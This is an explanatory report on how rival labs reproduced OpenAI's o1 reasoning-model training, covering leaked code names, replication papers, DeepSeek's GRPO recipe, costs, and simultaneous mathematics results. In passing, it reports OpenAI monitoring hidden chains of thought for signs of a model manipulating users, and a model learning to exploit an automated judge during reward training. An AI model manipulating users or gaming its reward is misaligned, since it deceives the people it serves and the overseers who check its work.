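Two days later the AI researcher Nathan Lambert tried to work out the rest in *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023). He noted that "Q" is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of an action, and that A\* is a classic search algorithm. Recent papers had shown how to make a language model produce a tree of reasoning steps, and OpenAI's own paper had shown how to score each step. Lambert concluded that OpenAI was probably combining the two and training on the scored results. People in the field had also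 been talking to him off the record about step-by-step rewards for six months, roughly since OpenAI's paper came out.

Others made similar guesses. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a collection of reactions posted online, includes a remark by DeepMind's Shane Legg that really creative problem solving requires search. The idea was a natural one, since DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had relied on tree search. But the guesses weren't independent. Everyone was interpreting the same few facts using the same papers and the example of AlphaGo, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

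The Q* report still gave rivals weak early evidence that the approach could work. Lambert correctly inferred from it that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning and large amounts of machine-written reasoning. A lab that acted on his guess would have been working on the right problem, but with a more complicated method than it needed.

In 2024 a second code name, Strawberry, leaked. Rivals could learn little from it except that the project was still going. Noam Brown, a member of the o1 team, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that people connected the name with a popular test question that chatbots tended to get wrong, how many r's there are in "strawberry". When the team noticed the question spreading, they worried that someone inside was leaking, but as far as they know it was a coincidence.

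### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

The release gave rivals much better information. OpenAI wrote that it had used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" to teach the model to think productively using its chain of thought. It also published two curves, one showing that accuracy rose with the compute used for this training and the other that it rose with the compute the model used to answer.

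The curves may have been the most useful part, because rivals could see from them that the approach worked and would probably keep improving with more compute. That matters to a company deciding how many chips to commit. Brown had wondered whether people would recognize the curves' significance and was surprised by how many did.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought. Developers had to pay for the hidden text without being able to read it, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called frustrating. OpenAI gave several reasons:

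- It wanted to be able to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user.
- For that to work, the model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". OpenAI therefore couldn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users text it hadn't trained in this way.
- It had also weighed "user experience" and "competitive advantage".

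Brown told Sequoia Capital that the decision wasn't contentious and compared it to keeping a model's weights private. The comparison makes sense for the capability, because a rival could have trained a model directly on the raw text.

Hiding o1's chains of thought did less to protect the technique, because OpenAI had published eight samples with the release. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined all eight. One math example was 18,751 tokens long and contained "But" 42 times and "Wait" 14 times. Outsiders could see from the samples that o1 detected its mistakes and tried other approaches.

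The o1 team revealed more in the Sequoia Capital interview, recorded soon after the release. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack when it made a mistake. They eventually tried simply letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and it began to backtrack and correct itself with almost no further help. Lightman, who had given the 2023 talk on checking each step, said a model trained with the new method scored higher on math tests than any specialized system the team had built before.

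For a rival that took these remarks seriously, the interview was probably more useful than all the earlier rumors, because it implied that nobody had to design the backtracking by hand. But the team didn't describe its training problems, its rewards or how it kept a long training run stable. Lightman also said that much of the difficulty at OpenAI lay in engineering, so a rival that understood the idea still had a lot of engineering to do.

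### How outsiders read the evidence

Lambert's first essay on o1 kept the main ideas of the Q* guess. He proposed that OpenAI rewarded each step during training and that the finished model did a shallow search when answering, choosing among several possible next steps. In December 2024 he took the opposite view in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*.

The disagreement turned partly on the second performance curve. It seemed to imply that OpenAI could set in advance how much computing o1 spent on a question, and the most intuitive way to do that is to vary the number of branches in a search. But Lambert realized that OpenAI could have drawn the same curve without any search:

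1. Ask the model each test question many times.
2. Sort the answers by how many tokens the model happened to use.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each group and plot it against length.

The curve rises if longer attempts at the same questions tend to be more accurate. Both explanations fit the published chart, so it couldn't show which was right.

Lambert's new explanation was that OpenAI had used verifiable rewards on many problems. Other models might help by finding where a failed attempt went wrong and suggesting a better next step. Some of the evidence came from Tulu 3, on which Lambert's team had used similar training and continued it well past the point where it was useful. The model started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

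Lambert blamed OpenAI for the confusion, arguing that its presentation of o1 had made people think of search. A reader replied that the official material had at first suggested the opposite, since OpenAI had called o1 a model, not a system, and each published chain of thought was plainly one continuous text without parallel branches. The reader had dropped this interpretation after Lambert's early posts made search seem quite possible, so at least in this case, expert commentary was more misleading than what OpenAI had published.

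*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1 that appeared the same month Lambert changed his mind, still treated search as central.

### The first O1 Replication Journey paper

Qin and colleagues, a mostly academic group with several members at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published progress reports on their attempt to understand o1. The first appeared on October 8, 2024, less than four weeks after o1's release. They didn't expect to match o1 and mainly wanted to spare others some trial and error.

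From the eight published examples, they concluded that they needed training data in which a solver makes mistakes, notices them and goes back. They tried four ways of producing it:

- **Tree search.** A model proposed several possible next steps at each point, and a second model judged which were correct.
- **A propose-and-critique loop.** The model chose for itself whether to continue, reflect, backtrack or stop.
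- **A debate between two models.** One did the reasoning, and the other told it when to reconsider.
- **Human writing.** People recorded their whole thought process while solving a problem, including the dead ends.

The first of these shows how much work the search idea could create. With three candidates at each of ten steps, the last layer of the tree alone has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, steps for a single problem, so the researchers had to discard most branches early. An existing open model was too unreliable at judging steps in hard problems, so they used o1-mini, a smaller model OpenAI had released alongside o1, to judge them instead. They then joined correct and incorrect branches into one long solution. Models trained on these raw drafts did poorly, and the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the drafts to read more naturally.

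They ended up with 327 examples and used them to train two versions of a small math model with 7 billion weights. For comparison, they also trained each version on 327 direct solutions taken from the same trees. They tested the results on 500 competition-style math problems:

| Training stage | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training on worked solutions | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| Plus 327 direct solutions | 38.6% | 34.8% |
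| Plus 327 solutions that include mistakes and corrections (instead of the direct ones) | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| Plus training to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones | 47.2% | 44.0% |

Examples that included mistakes improved the scores by about eight points more than direct solutions did. Qin and colleagues called this approach "journey learning" and thought it was the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded. They were right that long, self-correcting reasoning was valuable but, judging by what the o1 team said, wrong about where it came from. They built examples of it for the model to imitate, while OpenAI's model had developed it during reinforcement learning. Lambert quotes OpenAI as saying that training a model to improve its own chains of thought could work even better than having people write them.

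The method in the last row of the table is the closest to OpenAI's. The researchers had the model attempt each of 12,000 problems 20 times, sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right, and trained the model to prefer the correct ones. This training added only 0.2 and 1.2 points. They called this an initial result and left proper reinforcement learning for later. The main problem may have been a small model and too little training, but someone who saw only these numbers could easily have concluded that rewarding correct answers was not worth pursuing. For their next report, the researchers instead trained a model on o1-mini's outputs.

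### What the large labs knew

There is less public evidence about companies with bigger research teams. Jiang reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot to offer capabilities akin to OpenAI o1* that Moonshot had launched a version of its chatbot that could "think and reflect". The update also expanded the chatbot's web search. The company's announcement is not evidence that it had worked out OpenAI's training method by then.

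The one claim about what OpenAI itself believed comes from Buck, who writes that the company was initially quite secretive about reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, and adds: "I hear that they incorrectly assumed that the other companies knew about this." This is hearsay, with no named source or date. If it is true, OpenAI had a bigger lead than it realized, and even a well-informed lab can badly misjudge what its rivals know.

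This fits with a rumor Lambert passed on in November 2023 that at least one large company, perhaps Google, Anthropic or Cohere, was building an enormous dataset from step-by-step checking or AI feedback. If the rumor was true, a major rival was investing in a different approach while OpenAI worked on Q*. But this evidence is secondhand too, and a large company could have been trying several approaches at once.

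The length of OpenAI's private lead depends on whether it is measured from when OpenAI had the technique or from when it had a model as capable as o1. Buck gets ten months by counting from the Q* report to o1's release, treating Q* as an early form of o1. OpenAI probably had the technique for at least that long, since the project must have started before Reuters heard about it. It probably had the capability for less time, because the model Reuters described was solving grade-school problems, and OpenAI may not have had anything as good as o1 until well into 2024.

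## How other firms reproduced reasoning-model training

On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released reasoning models that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on math tests. Both companies also explained how they had trained their models, which OpenAI had not done for o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described DeepSeek's model, R1, and *Kimi k1.5* (2025) described Moonshot's. DeepSeek also published R1's weights. That September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

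### The recipe

The two companies used nearly the same method, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. Take a strong base model. DeepSeek started from V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token.
2. Collect problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's set included 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.
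3. Have the model try each problem many times, writing a chain of thought before each answer. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem.
4. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looks like.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failed ones.
6. Repeat thousands of times, leaving the model room to write longer answers.

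DeepSeek used 10,400 rounds of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version of its R1 reasoning model. In each round, the model tried 32 problems 16 times each, making about 5.3 million attempts in all. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

To guard against lucky guesses, Moonshot left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and dropped any problem whose answer the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. DeepSeek kept its multiple-choice questions and still got good results, so this precaution may not matter much.

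### Scoring a group of attempts

DeepSeek's training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem and gives it a score called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

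If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token in the four right attempts more likely and every token in the twelve wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

A rare success counts for more. If only one attempt in 16 is right, that attempt gets about +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model has to be strong partly because a weak one would fail every attempt at a hard problem. Moonshot had its model try each problem ten times to measure its difficulty. Training began with easier problems and later concentrated on those the model often got wrong.

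An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to predict how a half-finished attempt will turn out. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average instead. Moonshot dropped the second network too, partly because it would penalize a wrong step even when the model later caught and corrected it, which is a skill the model needs to practice. Like GRPO, Moonshot's method subtracted the average, but it didn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the example above, right answers would get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.

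### How the reasoning got longer

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early rounds and became frequent only after round 8,000. Around then, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. OpenAI's o1 team had reported something similar, saying that its model began to backtrack once it had more time to think.

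Moonshot's model also became more accurate as its answers got longer, but before reinforcement learning, Moonshot had already trained it on a small set of worked examples that included planning, checking and changing course. The company later added a penalty for long answers because they were expensive to produce.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, ran reinforcement learning again, trained on about 800,000 more examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The extra steps mostly made the model more pleasant to use, as R1-Zero's simpler training had already produced nearly all of the mathematical ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model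 follows everyday instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7%.

### What didn't work

DeepSeek tried rewarding each reasoning step and tree search, the two methods outsiders had expected OpenAI to be using, and gave up on both. Rewarding each step was difficult because it's often unclear what counts as a step or whether it is correct, and a model can learn to exploit an automated judge. Tree search had to deal with the huge number of ways a text can continue, and DeepSeek struggled to train a network that could tell which partial answers were promising.

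The recipe failed on small models as well. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. This may also be why Qin and colleagues, whose model had 7 billion weights, gained so little from rewarding correct answers.

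In *Lecture 5* of a post-training course, Lambert cites several sources suggesting that this kind of training became practical only with base models from about 2024 onward. That could explain why a similar idea from 2022, training a model on its own successful chains of thought, hadn't produced anything like o1. A rival that knew the full method in 2022 might not have been able to use it.

### How long rivals took

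Six companies released reasoning models within five and a half months of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI put on sale on September 12, 2024:

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 3.2 |
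| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 17, 2025 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 |

The earliest of these were not yet as good as o1. The DeepSeek and Moonshot papers give these scores on common tests, with OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 (contest math) | MATH-500 (contest math) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
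|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% | – |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |

R1 matched o1 in math and in programming contests but did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%. Its math scores don't seem to come from memorized test questions, because it also solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, a contest held after its release, compared with 80% for o1.

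OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months counting from the release of o1-preview, but only about five weeks counting from the December version of o1 that R1 matched. Counting from the first press report on Q* in November 2023 gives about 14 months, which is the best available estimate of OpenAI's lead in the technique if Q* was an early form of o1. The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside the two companies knows when either of them first got the technique to work.

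DeepSeek seems to have been further behind on base models than on reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model that nearly matched American ones 7 to 10 months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*.

The R1 paper ended much of the remaining secrecy. Less than a month later, on February 18, 2025, another group released Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Lambert describes as the first public dataset and code for this kind of training run. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside researcher said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came too soon after R1 to have drawn much from it, but for later models it's hard to distinguish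 what developers learned from OpenAI from what they learned from DeepSeek.

### What it cost

DeepSeek has published the chip time for its final training runs. It trained on NVIDIA's H800, a chip made to comply with American export controls, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, including the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
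| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The reasoning stages added only about 5% to the chip time used to train V3. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about eight days to train R1-Zero and for another three or four days to train R1. A company that already had a model as good as V3, and knew what to do, could therefore have added reasoning in about two weeks for less than $300,000.

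The total leaves out most of the earlier work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes prior research and experiments from its figure. The costs for R1 likewise omit trial runs on a model with 30 billion weights, which gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the method at full size. DeepSeek had plenty of hardware for such work, including a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips from before the export controls, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Amodei put its total hardware spending at about $1 billion, an unconfirmed figure reported by BGR, and thought the company's overall spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs.

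Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, V3, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵. The R1 figure is fairly solid. The usual rule for training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. Counting only the weights V3 uses for each token, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) got 2.9 × 10²⁴ by a different calculation. Some people doubted that so little compute could produce such a good model, since Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much and performed worse. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes the difference to better techniques in V3.

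The o1 figure is much weaker because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold gap is therefore mostly a guess about the two base models, and is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek's reasoning training took less compute than OpenAI's.

### Cheaper reproductions

Within two weeks of R1's release, academic groups had put out very cheap versions. TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley, applied R1-Zero's method to a model with 3 billion weights for less than $30. The model learned to check its work and try again, but mainly in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It didn't become good at math or programming in general. TinyZero showed that the basic effect was easy to produce on a narrow task, but it fell far short of reproducing R1.

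The other well-known example, s1, came from a team that included Stanford researchers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions in less than half an hour on 16 chips, and it beat o1-preview on contest math. The reasoning in those solutions came from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and the team used no reinforcement learning. The low training cost excludes Alibaba's work on the base model and Google's work on the reasoning. Because the method needs an existing reasoning model to copy, it could not have produced the first one.

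### Copies or independent discoveries?

DeepSeek's earlier work supports the case for independent discovery. DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1, in a paper about mathematical reasoning. Its failed experiments with step rewards and tree search also suggest that it didn't have OpenAI's training method, although a careful company might have tested those alternatives even if it did.

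Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying their method to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before o1 came out, so its training data couldn't have included o1's outputs. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. DeepSeek's first runs on small models had failed, but this one worked, perhaps because the model already specialized in math. The result is good evidence that long reasoning can develop without o1's outputs, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have tried the method without o1's example. The paper's wording could mean that DeepSeek did the experiment before o1 came out, which would make this a clear case of independent discovery, but it probably means only that the base model predates o1.

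DeepSeek may have got some help from OpenAI's older models. Its researchers acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they didn't add such text deliberately. Scientific American recounts press reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But V3's training data ran only to July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought once it was on sale. Copied text might have made V3 a better starting point, but it is unlikely to have been the main source of R1's reasoning.

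The strongest evidence of OpenAI's influence is the timing. None of the six companies had released a comparable model before o1-preview, and all six did within half a year of it. Better base models can explain part of this, because several companies may have reached the necessary level at around the same time. But OpenAI had also just published curves showing that the approach worked, and *Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI's announcement when introducing its own use of reinforcement learning. Since training could take as little as two weeks, even a company that started after September 12 had time to finish by January.

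DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's k1.5 probably came from a mixture of following OpenAI's example and independent discovery. OpenAI's release of o1 gave both companies a good reason to put people and chips on training reasoning models, and some idea of what a solution looked like. They then appear to have worked out most of the method themselves, using ideas that were already public. No public evidence suggests that either company needed a leak or a former OpenAI employee.

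### Was it only cheap at first?

Amodei argued in an essay on January 29, 2025 that rivals had caught up so easily because reasoning training was new. Companies were still spending little on it, so a modest amount of compute produced a large improvement, and any company with a strong base model could do the same. He thought making R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, which DeepSeek's figures later confirmed. But he wrote that it was only "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up. Amodei had an interest in making this argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the essay also called for export controls on chips.

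Spending did go up. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. The increase was smaller further from the frontier. MiniMax's M1, released that June, went through three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, about 75% more chip time than DeepSeek's reasoning stages took. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the cost of this stage as $530,000. Much of the compute in such training goes to generating the model's attempts. For Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, generating them took 5 to 14 times as much compute as learning from them, according to Lambert.

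Taken literally, Amodei's prediction was wrong, because more companies, not fewer, could make good reasoning models a year later. Lambert lists models from Alibaba, Xiaomi, Z.ai and NVIDIA, among others. By April 2025, Xiaomi had a model with only 7 billion weights that beat o1-mini on math and programming tests.

Amodei may have been right about the frontier, where the standard kept rising. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and doubts that better techniques or copying can fully make up for that gap. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

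## Mathematics results that two labs reached at the same time

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. Labs have therefore used mathematics to show what their unreleased models can do, and the results help establish when each lab had a given capability. Several times since 2025, two labs have shown much the same ability within days or weeks of each other.

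### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tried the July 2025 problems with unreleased models. The details come from OpenAI's team, interviewed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and from Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*:

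| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 19 | July 21 |
| Score | 35 of 42 (gold) | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Time | two sessions of 4.5 hours | within the same limit |
| Help | no tools or internet | a collection of good solutions to other problems, plus general hints |
| Graders | three former medalists | the Olympiad's own coordinators |

Both labs extended the training behind o1 and R1 to problems that don't have a single answer to check. OpenAI's three-person team began work only a few months before the contest. It worked on grading more open-ended answers and let the model think for hours instead of minutes. DeepMind used "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them. It also used new reinforcement learning methods that drew on theorem-proving data. Neither lab explained how it scored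 a proof during training.

The two-day gap between the announcements is almost no evidence of which lab reached the result first, because the contest set the date. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organizers had asked AI companies to wait until July 28. Even the order of the announcements therefore depended partly on which lab was willing to announce early.

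A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and taken two to three days. DeepMind must have reached the new standard during the following 12 months, and OpenAI very probably did too. If each lab was equally likely to reach it on any day of that year, the average gap between them would be four months, and the chance of a gap of two days or less would be about 1%.

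Because the contest problems were new, neither lab could have picked its target or found its answers by hearing about the other's success. Methods could still have spread between the labs earlier.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, four months after the Olympiad, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that solved the same five problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also explained how to train a model to write proofs. R1's rewards for correct final answers don't work for proofs, so DeepSeek trained a second model to judge them:

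1. Experts gave model-written proofs a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). DeepSeek trained a "verifier" to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.
2. The verifier could predict the right score while inventing flaws that weren't there. DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the flaws were real, and made its judgment part of the verifier's reward.
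3. A "generator" then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Its reward was 0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of the assessment.
4. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the results to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

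A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 0.76 + 0.24 = 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0 if the generator rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the generator describes the flaws accurately. The generator therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score that year was 90.

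DeepSeek's lag was probably longer than the four months counted from the July announcements. It tested its model after the Olympiad problems and solutions had been public for months, apparently without the contest's time limit, and its own experts graded the proofs. DeepSeek's model beat DeepMind's on the easier half of a set of proof problems that DeepMind had published, but was only "competitive" on the harder half.

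DeepSeek may nevertheless have caught up before the public could use either of the original models. OpenAI's researchers said their new methods weren't in GPT-5. By September, Google had given subscribers only a "lightweight" version of its system, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025). DeepSeek could read the solutions the two labs had posted, but it couldn't have distilled models that weren't available.

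### Why discoveries come in pairs

People often make the same discovery at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge it needs exists and enough people want it. Several people may then combine that knowledge in the same way.

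In 1961, Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person or group, 179 of which had exactly two discoverers. He suspected that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had more if publication hadn't led others to stop working on them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed the history of famous inventions, including the light bulb and the telephone, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) and found that nearly all had several inventors working at about the same time. The exceptions tended to involve a lucky accident.

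These studies don't show what share of all discoveries come in pairs. Ogburn and Thomas collected known coincidences rather than a random sample of inventions, and some paired discoveries on such lists were made years apart. Merton's suspicion is also hard to test, since an abandoned discovery seldom leaves a record.

The argument from shared inputs should apply strongly to AI labs, which read the same papers, buy or build similar chips, test their models on the same problems and now train them in broadly similar ways. When one lab's model becomes good enough to solve a problem, a rival's is probably close to solving it too.

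### Old ingredients, new models

In 2026 the labs moved from contests to problems that nobody had solved. The results below are ones that two groups reached, or nearly reached, within a short time:

| Problem | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI's internal model, announced in mid-May | Anthropic's Claude Mythos, soon afterward |
| Breakdown of the Euler fluid equations (two versions) | Two mathematicians using public models, August | OpenAI's internal model, early September |
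| 3SUM hypothesis | Anthropic's internal model, announced October 5 | Four researchers with a different algorithm, November 17 |
| Hyperclique hypothesis | Researchers using ChatGPT, October 12 | Another researcher using ChatGPT and Claude, published in November |
| Exponential time hypothesis | OpenAI's internal model, announced October 26 | Anthropic's model, announced the same day |

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers this saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring overhead, but it refutes the hypothesis. The same idea refutes a similar hypothesis about finding the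 shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

Anthropic's internal model found the algorithm by adapting a matrix multiplication method from 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Other researchers had already shown how to turn such an algorithm into faster solutions for both problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same general approach with different formulas, without success. Any lab with a good enough model therefore had everything it needed to reach the result. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues found another fast method, though by then they knew that one existed (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, 2026).

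On October 6, the day after the 3SUM paper came out, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Together they solve or make progress on 372 problems. The two releases mostly show that both labs had strong private models that autumn. The labs did not discover the same thing, and each company chose its own release date.

Two papers disproved the hyperclique hypothesis, which concerns a search problem in networks, using models that anyone could pay to use. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was given an algebraic approach on October 12 and that "[w]ith a little encouragement, it obtained the main result". Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, got the same result from a long chat with ChatGPT and refined it with Claude. The input the two attempts shared was largely the model itself. The 3SUM paper may have encouraged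 both, but a public model could evidently do related work a week after Anthropic revealed what its private one had done.

### What a rumor can do

Anthropic's staff chose the unit-distance problem because OpenAI had just solved it, so they already knew it could be solved. This weakens the result as evidence of independent discovery, although The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos, which the public couldn't use, often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

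An inaccurate rumor had a similar effect in September. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says its researchers heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. One of these involved the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. There was a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

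About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first settled a version of the question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. Eighty-eight hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a flow that breaks down. The company told reporters the work had cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

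The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) writes that they had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before a breakthrough on August 15. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumor of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone else's AI agents to find it.

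Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair published it. An OpenAI mathematician told Scientific American (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*) that the company's Euler proof used totally different methods. Its Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach similar to the pair's, but two other mathematicians had developed that approach first. OpenAI also says it had assigned all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to its agents. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

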